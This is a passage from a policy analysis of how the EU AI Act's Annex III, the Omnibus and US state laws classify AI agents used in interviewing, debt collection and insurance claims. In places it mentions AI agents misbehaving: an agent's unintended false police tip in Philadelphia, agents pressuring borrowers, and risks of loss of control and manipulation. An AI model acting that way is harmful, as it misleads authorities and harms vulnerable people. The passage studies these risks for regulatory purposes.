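The Commission can also change the filter, which exempts listed systems that do only minor tasks. Under Article 6(6), it may add or modify conditions if it has concrete and reliable evidence that some listed systems pose no significant risk. Under Article 6(7), it must delete a condition if similar evidence shows that this is necessary to maintain protection. The Commission can therefore widen the exemption in small steps but can narrow it only by removing a whole condition.

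The provider of an agent that interviews applicants and hands over only a transcript would claim that the agent performs a "preparatory task". The Commission could end that argument by deleting the exemption for such tasks, but this would also make high-risk a harmless tool that finds the legal provisions relevant to a benefits case. The Commission has no obvious power to add "unless the system questions people" to the exemption, because Article 6(6) requires evidence of low risk.

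Any other change needs legislation, which the Commission must propose and both Parliament and the Council must approve. This includes adding areas to Annex III, adding bans, and changing the definition of intended purpose or the Article 25 rule on when a customer becomes the provider.

### The timetable for reviews

The Commission received its power to amend the list for five years from 1 August 2024. It must report on how it has used the power by the start of November 2028, about nine months before the period ends. The power then renews for another five years unless Parliament or the Council opposes this at least three months before the end. Either of them can also revoke it at any time, but acts already in force would remain valid.

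*Article 112*, as reproduced by RGPD, also requires the Commission to assess once a year whether Annex III and the list of bans need amending, and to send its findings to Parliament and the Council. This duty lasts as long as the delegated power does. The Commission must review Annex III's eight areas by 2 August 2028 and every four years after that.

These duties require the Commission to review and report, but not to amend anything. Nobody outside the Commission has a right to apply for a new entry and receive a reasoned decision.

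Article 112 set the review dates before the Omnibus delayed the high-risk rules. The rules for Annex III now start on 2 December 2027, so the Commission will have at most eight months of experience with them when the review of the areas is due. The Omnibus did not change Article 112 to allow for this.

### The first yearly review

The Commission missed its August 2025 deadline for the first review, as *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in March 2026. The Commission adopted the report on 20 May 2026. By then much of the evidence was about a year old, because it had consulted national governments in May and June 2025 and the public from 6 June to 18 July 2025.

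Many member states told the Commission that they saw no need to change Annex III, and seven confirmed this in writing. They considered amendments premature while the high-risk rules did not apply and the Commission had not explained the existing entries.

The public consultation drew 547 responses. About a fifth of respondents wanted new or broader entries, or questioned whether the annex needed new areas. The European Commission reports that a substantial number considered the list adequate, but it counted everyone who left the question blank as satisfied, so the consultation gives little evidence of how many actually were. Most respondents did not support removing any entry.

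Of the 409 respondents that answered for an organisation, 150 were companies, 93 were associations and five were consumer organisations. Several of the gaps that agents create affect borrowers, tenants and patients, who had few specialised representatives among the respondents. Another 56 responses came from civil society organisations, which may have partly made up for this.

The Commission amended nothing. It put several uses on a list for monitoring instead:

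- debt collection and enforcement, which some respondents wanted listed because energy, telecoms and financial companies increasingly use AI for it;
- tenant screening and decisions about who can get telecoms or utility contracts;
- insurance other than life and health, such as car, home and disability cover;
- AI companions and chatbots that offer mental support;
- a wider range of systems in critical infrastructure, beyond safety components;
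- public authorisations, such as driving licences and firearms permits.

The list also includes political disinformation, which came up in the Commission's analysis of incidents. It does not include AI agents, and the report does not discuss them as a subject.

One of these items, debt collection, is close to the collection agent that agrees instalments with borrowers. The European Commission thinks debt collection could fall within the area of essential services or that of justice, so it thinks the first condition of Article 7 can be met. It wants to know how intensively companies use AI systems for debt collection and what harm these systems do, especially to vulnerable consumers.

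The Commission's responses to other proposals suggest how much evidence it expects. When a concern was raised about AI that personalises lessons for self-taught learners, the Commission replied that there was limited empirical evidence of high risk and that it had found no incidents. It found "scant evidence" on licences and permits. Both answers are reasonable for those uses, but the absence of incidents is a poor test for agents that interview or bargain, because the harm they do rarely makes the news.

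The Commission gave a different reason for waiting on AI companions. It wants to see how well other rules work first, because bans on manipulation, transparency duties, data protection law and the rules for online platforms might already deal with the worst cases. It conceded that most self-help chatbots could not be placed under any current use case.

Some of the items may not need an amendment. The Commission described its guidelines as still in preparation, but it had published a draft the day before. Under that draft, the entry on creditworthiness already covers an agent that judges whether a prospective tenant can afford the flat. Guidelines can't extend the insurance entry to car insurance, because it names only life and health insurance.

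The Commission's case for waiting is strongest where the meaning of an entry is unsettled. If it had added tenant screening in 2025, the list might now contain two overlapping entries for one activity. But the Commission expects to judge the list better once the high-risk rules apply, so the Omnibus has lengthened the wait by delaying those rules sixteen months. If the Commission insists on evidence from enforcement, the yearly review due in 2028 will be the first that can use it.

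The Commission wrote that its next assessment was due in 2026, but no second report seems to have appeared by the end of November. On 24 November, Uuk covered that month's meetings of the Act's advisory bodies in some detail and did not mention a second report.

AI agents were at least on the agenda of the Advisory Forum's November meeting, where members discussed either agents or AI companions, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. Companions were already on the monitoring list in May. If the Forum takes up agents, the next review can draw on its work, though the Forum can only advise.

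### General-purpose models and ChatGPT

The Commission has not used its power to amend the risk list by delegated act, but legislators have changed the Act's scope twice in response to new technology or new pressure. A delegated act could not have made either change.

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI systems by use and had no chapter on general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, during the negotiations, and within weeks people were using it for homework, legal drafting and job applications. A product with so many uses did not fit naturally into a list of uses. According to the European Parliament's research service, Parliament and the Council added the chapter on general-purpose models to the proposal.

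The Council had been working on rules for general-purpose systems before ChatGPT's release, and the position it adopted on 6 December 2022, six days after the release, already contained some. ChatGPT made the subject urgent. The final rules differ from that first attempt in that they apply to the models themselves, with heavier duties for the most capable.

Legislators also revised the list of uses considerably during the three years of negotiations before the Act became law. The Commission had proposed 21 use cases in eight areas, and the final annex has 25, also in eight areas. Legislators added uses including life and health insurance and systems meant to influence elections, and removed some law enforcement entries. The list has not changed in the two years since the Act became law.

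The response to ChatGPT was fairly quick for a law of this size. The final text appeared in July 2024, about 19 months after ChatGPT's release, and the duties for models began to apply in August 2025. The Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

But legislators were lucky that the whole text was still open when ChatGPT appeared, so they could add a chapter. Had it appeared in late 2024, the Commission could not have used Article 7 to respond, because a general-purpose model is not a use within one of the listed areas. It would have had to propose a new law, as it would now for general-purpose agents.

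### The Omnibus

The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025, mainly to simplify the Act and delay the high-risk rules. Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). According to the Future of Life Institute, the Council followed on 29 June and the law entered into force on 27 July, just over eight months after the proposal.

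A deadline explains much of that speed. Without the Omnibus, the high-risk rules for Annex III would have started on 2 August 2026, six days after the Omnibus entered into force and before most of the technical standards were ready. Companies and governments both wanted to avoid that. There is no similar deadline for a decision about agents.

Parliament and the Council also used the negotiations to add a ban on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, before the Commission's review had produced one. In March 2026, the Commission had told MEP Sergey Lagodinsky that the existing bans did not cover sexual deepfakes. It explained in its review report that the nearest bans concern systems that manipulate people into harmful behaviour or exploit their vulnerabilities, and that an image generator does neither to the person it depicts.

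The report still described a "potential regulatory gap" to analyse further in the same month that legislators agreed to close it. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, about nine months after the Commission's letter. Legislation can therefore be faster than the yearly review when nearly everyone agrees that a practice is wrong and the victims are easy to identify. Such agreement is unlikely in the case of an agent that bargains too hard over a phone contract.

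The Omnibus also moved the machinery law to another part of Annex I, which lists product laws, so the Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to AI in machinery. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation by delegated act, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

The European Trade Union Confederation objects to the move. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, describe a forklift whose AI should brake before a collision but fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes. Nobody can determine whether the sensors, the training data or the AI itself was at fault. They argue that the AI Act had duties for such cases, that the Machinery Regulation has none yet, and that the Act already contained ways to avoid duplicate paperwork. Manufacturers may rely on the AI Act's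 technical standards in the meantime, but a standard can't create a protection that the law doesn't guarantee.

Ståhl and Romani's criticism is stronger on substance than on timing. The Act's rules for AI in regulated products were due to apply in August 2027, and the Omnibus delayed them for all products until August 2028, the date by which the machinery rules must apply. If the Commission meets its deadline, workers will wait no longer than they would have under the delayed AI Act. But the Commission could miss the deadline, or the new requirements could be weaker, and Ståhl and Romani are right that nobody knows yet how each safeguard will be carried over.

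Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. She argues that the Omnibus mostly bought time and that its changes were "more cosmetic than real." The machinery change made a real difference to those manufacturers, but hardly any to the companies that build hiring or lending agents. Those companies have more time, and small firms have simpler paperwork, but the list that determines whether the duties apply to them has not changed.

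So neither side got a new decision about Annex III. The Omnibus did give the Commission further delegated powers, which show that legislators can write looser conditions when less is at stake. The Commission may amend Annex XIV, the table of codes for assessment bodies that mentions "Agentic AI", whenever technical progress or new scientific evidence justifies it, without having to compare risks or stay within fixed areas.

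### Lists that change more often

The EU has long experience with lists that the Commission updates by delegated act, and they have changed at very different rates.

Exporters need a licence to send dual-use items (goods and software with both civilian and military uses) out of the EU. The current regulation dates from 2021, and the Commission updated its list of controlled items at least five times between January 2022 and November 2025. The 2025 update added controls on quantum computers and chipmaking equipment, among other things.

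The EU's list of hazardous substances restricted in electrical and electronic equipment has grown much more slowly. It began with six, including lead, mercury and cadmium. In a 2011 directive, legislators kept these six and told the Commission to look at four more as a priority. In 2015 the Commission added four, three of them from that priority list, and the restriction took effect for most products in July 2019. By the end of 2025 the Commission had added no others.

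The same directive also has a list of exemptions, such as permitted uses of lead in certain solders, and the Commission has amended that list dozens of times.

| List | Who can change it | What justifies a change | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses of AI (Annex III) | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Risk at least equal to that of listed uses, within eight areas | No change since August 2024 |
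| Dual-use items | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Mostly commitments made in international export control groups | At least five updates in four years |
| Restricted substances in electronics | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Assessment of risks to health and the environment, and of substitutes | One round of additions between 2011 and 2025 |
| Exemptions for those substances | Same, usually after a company applies | No workable or safer substitute | Dozens of amendments |
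| High-impact AI in South Korea | Government, by presidential decree | Significant effect on life, safety or basic rights | In force only since January 2026 |

The legal procedure is almost the same for all the EU lists, so it can't explain the difference between them. Who prepares a change and who needs it matter more.

For dual-use items, governments negotiate the technical details in international groups such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and related technology. The Commission then updates the EU list to match what member states have agreed there. It doesn't have to prove again that each item is dangerous, and it can describe most items by measurable properties, such as the performance of a chip. Russia belongs to several of these groups, however, and reaching agreement in them has become harder since it invaded Ukraine.

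The exemptions change often because they expire, usually after five or seven years. A manufacturer that still needs lead in a component has to apply for renewal in time, and the Commission has to answer. Companies with money at stake therefore collect much of the evidence.

To restrict a further substance, the Commission has to show the harm, examine the alternatives and face the manufacturers who would bear the cost. Adding a use to Annex III most resembles this process. The benefits go to people who may not know that an agent has treated them badly, the costs fall on identifiable vendors, and no international body drafts the entries. If the comparison holds, one round of additions in a decade or more would be unsurprising, and a use on the monitoring list could take four years to become an entry. This is only one precedent, and the Commission may feel more pressure over AI than over plasticisers.

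Under export controls, authorities can also require a licence for an unlisted item if, for example, it may be intended for weapons of mass destruction. Annex III has no similar provision, so a vendor whose agent matches no entry has no high-risk duties until the list changes.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, lets the government add areas to its list of high-impact uses by presidential decree. The Act defines high-impact AI as systems that may significantly affect human life, physical safety or basic rights and that operate in listed areas. It names ten areas, including energy, health care and the evaluation of pupils. One entry covers judgements or evaluations that significantly affect a person's rights and duties, such as hiring and loan screening.

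The residual entry lets the South Korean government add an entirely new area without returning to parliament, which the European Commission cannot do. The government could add AI companions, or agents that negotiate consumer contracts, if it judged their effects significant enough. Companies can also ask the responsible ministry to confirm whether their system counts as high-impact, so the government should learn about doubtful cases earlier than it would from news reports.

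However, the entry on hiring and loans still depends on the words "judgement" and "evaluation", so an agent that only bargains raises much the same question in Korea as in Europe. The residual entry also makes the law less predictable for companies. Because the Act is less than a year old, it is too early to know whether the government will use its wider power more often than the Commission has used its narrower one.

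### Which gaps for agents a delegated act could close

The Commission may be able to add agents that now fall outside Annex III, depending on the area they work in, the evidence of risk, and whether the list is the source of the problem.

| Gap | Could a delegated act close it? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Agent decides claims on private health insurance | Yes, by rewording entry 5(c) | Political will |
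| Agent interviews applicants but gives no score | Yes, by naming interviews in entry 4(a) | Possibly unnecessary, since the entry probably covers it |
| Agent agrees instalments on a private debt | Yes, at least for debts tied to essential services | Evidence of harm |
| Agent handles car or home insurance | Probably | Whether the cover counts as essential |
| Agent haggles over rent or a phone tariff | In principle | Showing that the risk equals that of listed uses |
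| Agent bargains over a used car | No | No suitable area |
| AI companion | Mostly no | No suitable area for most of them |
| General-purpose agent used for hiring although its vendor excludes this | No | Definition of intended purpose |
| Agent whose purpose drifts during use | No | Article 25 |
| Agent that does something nobody intended | No | Definition of intended purpose |

The gap for insurance claims is the easiest to close. Entry 5(c) is in the right area and already covers life and health insurers, so the Commission would only have to add claims handling to "risk assessment and pricing". A refusal to pay for an operation can do as much harm as an excessive premium, which fairly easily satisfies the comparison of risks. Yet this change is not on the monitoring list. The respondents whose concerns the Commission recorded asked about other kinds of insurance, not about claims under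 life and health insurance, which the agent handles.

Debt collection is a better test of the amendment procedure because the arguments are more balanced. Suppose the Commission proposed an entry for systems "intended to be used to collect payments owed by natural persons for essential services, or to agree the terms of repayment". This wording would name what the agent does, so a lender could no longer argue that its agent falls outside the list because it evaluates nobody.

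Several criteria in Article 7(2) would favour the entry. A borrower in arrears can't easily avoid the lender's agent, knows less than the lender, and may be in financial distress. The agent acts on its own during the call, and the resulting agreement is hard to undo.

The lender would answer that EU consumer credit law already requires lenders to show reasonable forbearance, where appropriate, before going to court, and that existing law is also one of the criteria. It could add that there is little evidence of harm, because the study of the Chinese online lender did not measure hardship. The Commission would need data on complaints, missed rent payments or new borrowing among people whom agents had called. National authorities could start collecting this data now, and Article 7 does not require the Commission to wait for the high-risk rules to apply.

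The restriction to essential services would also leave a gap. A borrower who is behind on a holiday loan receives the same call from the same agent, but the Commission doesn't regard that loan as an essential service. The Commission might be able to rely on the area of justice instead, since it has suggested that debt enforcement could belong there. That link is plausible when the agent prepares a court claim, but weak when it only phones the borrower.

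Haggling over rent or a phone tariff meets the area test but probably not the risk test. The experiments with unequal agents found price differences of a few per cent for buyers, which would be hard to equate with being refused a loan or a job. An agent that bargained with tenants facing eviction might meet the risk test. The Commission could draft an entry that narrow, but each narrow entry adds another boundary for vendors and regulators to dispute.

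The Commission's power to amend the list is limited for general-purpose agents. It might add an entry for "systems capable of filtering job applications, whatever purpose the provider states". But Article 7(1) lets it add only systems that are "intended to be used" in a listed area, so the provider's stated purpose would still matter. A vendor could ask the Court of Justice to annul such an entry, with a good chance of success.

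The same limit protects a vendor that excludes hiring in all its documents, even if its customers use the agent only for hiring. The Commission can revise its guidelines faster than any law can be amended, but the guidelines can't change the definition they interpret.

The Commission also could not use a delegated act to settle whether a single instruction makes a small firm the provider. That depends on Article 25, which the legislators have just amended. They rewrote the original maker's duties toward the new provider but left open what counts as changing a system's purpose. They could have answered that question in the same eight months if anyone had pressed them to.

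The list has no trigger that covers unintended actions, such as the false police tip in Philadelphia. Covering them would require a trigger like the foreseeability test in the ban on intimate images, and only Parliament and the Council could extend that test to agents.

No listed area covers AI companions or ordinary consumer bargaining, so adding them would require a new one. The Act requires a review by August 2028, but the Commission can propose a new area at any time. If it waits for the review and then proposes one immediately, the change would become law around April 2029 if the procedure takes as long as the Omnibus did, or in late 2031 if it takes as long as the AI Act itself. Companies would then probably get a transition period before any duties applied.

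## Laws and proposals that use a different trigger

The European Commission can add uses to Annex III, but an agent's risk may depend on how it behaves rather than on the use its provider sells it for. Some laws therefore use a different trigger, such as the form of a tool's output, the effect of a decision on a person, or the power of the underlying model. Researchers have also proposed using what an agent has permission to do as the trigger. Each trigger gives different results for the interviewing, collection and claims agents.

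### New York City: scores and rankings

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 regulates hiring software based on its output. The law covers any process derived from machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI that "issues simplified output, including a score, classification, or recommendation" (quoted by the law firm Gibson Dunn, 2023). The output must also substantially assist or replace a person's discretion in an employment decision.

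An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor divides the selection rate of each sex and ethnic group by the rate of the most selected group. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) gives an example in which a tool advances 52% of white applicants and 44% of Black applicants, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. The employer must publish the ratios and notify candidates at least ten business days before it uses the tool. The city sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a poor result may keep using the tool, subject to ordinary discrimination law.

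The final rule defines simplified output as a prediction or classification, such as a rating of someone's technical skills or a ranking of cover letters. It excludes the output of tools that "translate or transcribe existing text", such as a transcript of an audio interview. A voice agent that phones 400 applicants and hands over only transcripts therefore falls outside the law. The agent does more than transcribe, since it supplies half of each conversation, but the transcripts still contain no prediction or classification. The agent may well classify an answer as vague before it asks a follow-up question, but it never issues that classification to anybody.

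Small changes to the product would bring it back under the law. If the agent wrote "strong candidate" at the top of a transcript, that would be a recommendation. If it hung up on applicants who lacked a required licence, it would be screening them out, with the employer relying on nothing else. The law concerns only screening for hiring and promotion, so salary negotiation, debts and insurance claims stay outside it in any case.

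The law does not cover every agent that ranks candidates. Under the final rule, a tool substantially assists a decision only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors. For example, the law applies if an employer gives the agent's ranking a weight of 40%, the CV 30% and a written test 30%, but not if the weights are 30%, 35% and 35%, even though the agent has held the same interviews. Many recruiters use no numerical weights, so the employer in effect decides whether the law applies.

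For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Employers that posted neither were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may have used no such tool, and others may have used their discretion to conclude that their tool fell outside the definition. The researchers call this "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell which explanation applies.

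A New York State Comptroller audit of the city's enforcement, published in December 2025, found that the department had received only two complaints in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's information line, three quarters never reached the department. Weak enforcement, which a better definition would not have fixed, thus explains part of the record.

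An output trigger has an advantage because a score gives an auditor something to measure. But the city's own calculation doesn't need a score. It uses the number of applicants in each group and the number who advance, and an employer has both figures even when an interview produces only a transcript. The city could require that calculation whenever software interviews applicants. The result would mix the agent's influence with the recruiters' choices, as in the Philippine trial, but it would still show any disparity that needs explaining.

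### Colorado: the effect on the person

Colorado passed a broad AI law in May 2024, delayed it in 2025 and replaced it in 2026 before it had applied. The original law classed a system as high-risk if it made, or was a "substantial factor" in making, a consequential decision about someone's job, loan, home or similar interest. A substantial factor was something generated by AI that assisted in the decision and could alter its outcome. The definition included any AI-generated content about a person that the company used as a basis for the decision.

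Colorado's legislature delayed the start of its AI Act from February to June 2026. In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop the law, and the federal government moved to join the case (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026, *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*). The state's attorney general agreed to suspend enforcement. On 14 May the governor signed a replacement that takes effect on 1 January 2027. It drops the duties to guard against algorithmic discrimination, run a risk management programme and assess impacts every year. Companies must instead tell people about the technology and give them certain rights after a bad outcome.

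The new trigger in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires that a technology "materially influence" a consequential decision. A consequential decision is a "decision, determination, or action" that relates to someone's access to, eligibility for, selection for, or compensation in education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care, or essential government services. Differences in price and other terms also count if they are reasonably likely to materially limit a person's access. A technology materially influences a decision if its output is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome.

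This wording covers the private insurer's claims agent, which the EU list does not, because the insurance domain expressly includes "claims adjudication". It also covers an agent that negotiates starting pay with a candidate, because the definition includes compensation. A company whose agent negotiates with freelance translators has no such duties, because the employment domain covers only jobs that create, or may create, an employer-employee relationship.

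The collection agent has a fair chance of falling under the law. In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) proposed a definition of financial services that includes "installment payment plans". The statute's provision on overlap with federal credit law also mentions decisions about the "servicing" of credit. The lender would reply that it provided its service when it made the loan, and that allowing six months to pay instead of twelve doesn't deny anyone access to anything. That reply is weak for a borrower who can't repay in six months. The law doesn't cover a phone company's bargaining agent, because telecoms is not one of its domains.

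It is unclear whether the law covers an interview that ends in a transcript. The law's definition of the technology includes "other information" that assists a decision, which describes a transcript well. But the law excludes tools that an individual uses "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review. The employer would rely on that exclusion, and the applicant would answer that an agent that chooses its own questions does more than present information. The applicant's argument would have been easier under the repealed law, because a transcript is content about a person, and such content only had to be capable of altering the outcome.

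### What counts as influence

The legislature left it to the attorney general to clarify when an output materially influences a decision. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two definitions of a minor factor. Under the strict one, an output was minor only if its impact was "trifling, trivial, or incidental". Under the looser one, it was minor if it was not a substantial factor, and it could be minor if independent information played a significantly larger role. The looser definition reused the phrase "substantial factor", which the legislature had just repealed, for a narrower purpose.

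In both versions, the department would presume that an output influenced a decision if the output ranked, scored, classified or recommended a person or otherwise limited the options, the decision-maker saw it, and the decision was consistent with it. The law firm Fisher Phillips observes in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* that this fits most screening software, CV rankers and products that score structured interviews. It doesn't fit a bare transcript, but it can fit a half-page summary, because the presumption also covers any "other inference", which the draft defines as an opinion, characterisation or non-objective conclusion. A comment such as "Explains things clearly, little experience with budgets" is surely an inference of this kind.

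Businesses object that the presumption wrongly treats agreement with a tool as influence by it. Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, argues that the presumption applies even when a trained reviewer reaches the tool's conclusion independently. This happens more often as the tool becomes more accurate. If a recruiter would agree with the agent on 80% of applicants without seeing its ranking, the presumption could apply to all of those decisions even though the ranking changed none of them.

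That is true, but the employer can rebut the presumption, and it can find out how the recruiter decided much more easily than the applicant can. A recruiter who writes down a judgement before opening the ranking has good evidence of independence. Without the presumption, the attorney general would have to prove what the recruiter was thinking. The department chose the looser definition in its interim draft of 6 October, which Crenshaw welcomed. Consumer groups including EPIC called for stronger rules at the department's public hearing on 26 October.

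Staney (2026) reports in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* that the attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November with the presumption still in them. Staney expects employers to need evidence of what else the recruiter looked at, how much time the recruiter had, and whether the recruiter had the authority to disagree. In Staney's experience, few hiring teams have written any of this down.

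### What a rejected applicant gets in Colorado

If the technology materially influenced a decision that went against someone, the company has 30 days to describe the decision and the technology's part in it. The person can then ask to see and correct the personal data behind the decision, and request a human review where that is commercially reasonable. The August draft would require the main reasons to be specific. For example, the company could say it based the decision on the applicant's credit score and length of employment, but citing "internal standards" would not be enough.

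This could help the applicant who "helped run" a project and was never asked about its budget. If the rejection gives lack of experience with money as the reason, she learns that something was missing. She can correct a false statement of fact, such as "has never managed a budget", but not a score, a prediction or an opinion. The human reviewer must consider the primary evidence and must not default to the system's output. But if the primary evidence is the transcript, it still contains no answer about the budget, and the reviewer would need to phone her to get one.

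The duties also apply to the twelve-person firm that told a general-purpose agent to shortlist 60 applicants. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) points out that Colorado has no exemption for small organisations. A company that uses the technology to influence a hiring decision is a deployer, whatever the vendor intended. A general chatbot stays outside the law only if its usage policy prohibits such use and nobody has configured or intended it for a consequential decision. The office manager's instruction probably rules out that exclusion. Under the AI Act, possibly nobody would be responsible in the same case.

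The law combines this wide coverage with weak protections. It doesn't require anyone to test the agent before it phones people, and most rights begin only after the rejection. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, and until 2030 a company usually gets 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement.

### California: whether a person still decides

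California's rules on automated decision-making, made under the state's privacy law, also start to apply on 1 January 2027. They cover businesses that use technology to "substantially replace" human decision-making in a significant decision, which means deciding without human involvement. According to Zweifel-Keegan, human involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

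An agent might interview 400 applicants and recommend rejecting 380 of them. A recruiter who clicks "approve" every ten seconds would finish the rejections in just over an hour. She has the authority to disagree, but she has analysed nothing, so the rules apply. If she reads the transcripts and sometimes overrules the agent, the rules do not apply, even to the interviews the agent conducted.

An earlier California draft would also have covered technology that "substantially facilitated" a human decision, but the final rules dropped those words after strong opposition from business. The legal blog Byte Back (2026) notes that Colorado's definition of the technology has no equivalent of California's human involvement test. A ranking that a recruiter reviews properly is therefore outside the California rules, while a Colorado employer may have to show that other information mattered much more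 than the ranking.

California's rules mostly do not cover the claims agent, because they do not list insurance. A patient would have to argue that refusing to pay for an operation amounts to denying health care. The collection agent acts without human involvement, but California covers only the "provision or denial" of a service, while Colorado also covers its terms. California's privacy law exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law protects, which removes much of what a lender's agent would use. The rules also exclude small firms, because they apply only to businesses that have annual revenue of roughly $28 million or more, hold data on 100,000 people or households, or get more than half of their revenue from selling or sharing personal data.

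Where the rules apply, they give people more protection before a decision than Colorado does. The business must explain in advance how the technology works and how the business would decide about someone who opts out. It must then offer either the opt-out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the result. An employer does not have to offer the opt-out for a tool that only assesses ability to do the job, if the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate.

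Any test of this kind gives employers a reason to add a person to the process for appearance's sake. The word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR creates the same problem in Europe. California's three conditions make this harder, and an employer that meets them honestly gives applicants something of value. But the human involvement that exempts an agent from the rules comes after the conversation with the applicant, so a recruiter who can overrule the agent's recommendation still can't change which questions it asked.

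### Capability: the models behind the agents

The AI Act itself has a trigger that does not depend on use. Developers of general-purpose models have extra duties if a model poses "systemic risk", meaning that its most advanced capabilities could do serious harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that the model is an exception.

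The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include the model's "level of autonomy and scalability, the tools it has access to", and its reach, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 businesses in the EU are registered users. These properties make a model useful for agents, so the Commission could in principle designate a model because it mainly powers agents.

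The developer of a designated model must evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the risks it finds, secure the model and report serious incidents to the AI Office. These duties apply whether or not anyone markets the model for a particular use, such as recruitment. That makes capability the best of the existing triggers for harm that nobody intended, such as the false tip to the Philadelphia police. However, a threshold based on training compute is more likely to miss small models, and Claude Haiku 4.5 belongs to Anthropic's smallest line.

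The capability trigger has little effect on the three example agents. Nannini and colleagues explain that the law treats an agent built on somebody else's model as two things, a model and a system, which often have different providers. The systemic-risk duties fall on the model's provider. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that adapts a model normally becomes its provider only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute, and a firm that builds an interviewing agent uses far less than that.

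The kinds of harm don't match well either. The code of practice that many developers follow lists four risks to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Manipulation is the closest to what a debt-collection agent does when it presses borrowers too hard. An evaluation of the model might show that it is dangerously persuasive, but not that one lender has told it never to offer borrowers more than six months to repay.

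A few developers supply the models for thousands of agents, so when they find and fix a flaw in a model, it disappears from all the agents that use that model at once. No authority could test every interviewing agent on the market, but it can test the models underneath. These tests would not cover everything that affects an agent's behaviour. In experiments by Bisconti and colleagues, the software around a model changed how often the model followed unsafe requests.

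### Authority: what an agent may do

Nannini and colleagues propose a method that starts from the agent's actions. They argue that the laws that apply to an agent depend on the field in which it works, its external actions, and whose rights those actions affect. A regulator learns little from an agent's internal design, because most agents work in much the same way, with a language model that calls tools. The provider's basic task is therefore to list all of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people.

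The paper's table of nine kinds of agent shows why this is useful. A coding agent writes software, runs tests and may publish the result. If its code ends up in a product with digital elements, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act becomes relevant, which a provider considering only the AI Act could miss. An accounting agent extracts data from invoices and triggers payments, which raises data protection questions about staff and suppliers. If it also judges creditworthiness, it is high-risk under the AI Act.

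An inventory for the claims agent would list reading medical records, writing to patients, refusing claims and ordering payments. The refusals would point to Article 22 of the GDPR, and the records to the stricter rules on health data. The collection agent's inventory would record that it changes what a borrower owes. But the method only identifies duties that already exist. The private insurer's claims agent would still not be high-risk under the AI Act, because Annex III has no entry for it.

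A legislator could go further and apply special duties to any agent that has certain permissions, such as spending money, signing contracts or refusing a benefit without approval, whatever its provider calls it. Permissions are easier to check than intentions because they are set in software. Nannini and colleagues recommend enforcing them outside the language model rather than through instructions to it. If a claims agent may pay at most €500, the payment system should reject any larger order.

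Other researchers would grade agents by how much they do alone. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang distinguish five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They suggest that an independent body could certify the highest level at which an agent may run. If a claims agent needed its user to sign every refusal, the user would be an approver. If it sent refusals by itself, the user would be an observer, and the agent would need a higher certificate.

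| Agent | Permissions it needs | Likely grade by permissions | Harm that the grade may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewer that returns transcripts | Phone calls, storing a file | Low | Poor or uneven questions |
| Collection agent | Phone calls, changing a repayment plan | Medium to high | Pressure during the call |
| Claims agent | Reading records, refusing and paying claims | High | Never asking for the letter that would prove the claim |
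| General-purpose agent with open web access | Almost anything | High | Little, though the grade would not identify a particular use |

The interviewer's low grade shows the weakness of both ideas. An agent that is only permitted to talk can still do a good deal of harm. Autonomy is also a poor measure of danger on its own, since an agent that books meeting rooms without asking anyone is highly autonomous and nearly harmless. A workable rule would have to combine an agent's authority with its field of use, so it would again need a list of uses.

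Permissions also change after sale, often because the customer changes them. This is a problem for a law that classifies the product once, before it reaches the market, but less of a problem if the duty falls on whoever grants a permission, when they grant it. A lender that lets an agent write off debts knows it has done so, but the office manager's firm, which connected an email account and a folder of applications, might not realise that doing so was legally significant.

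### Rules written for agents

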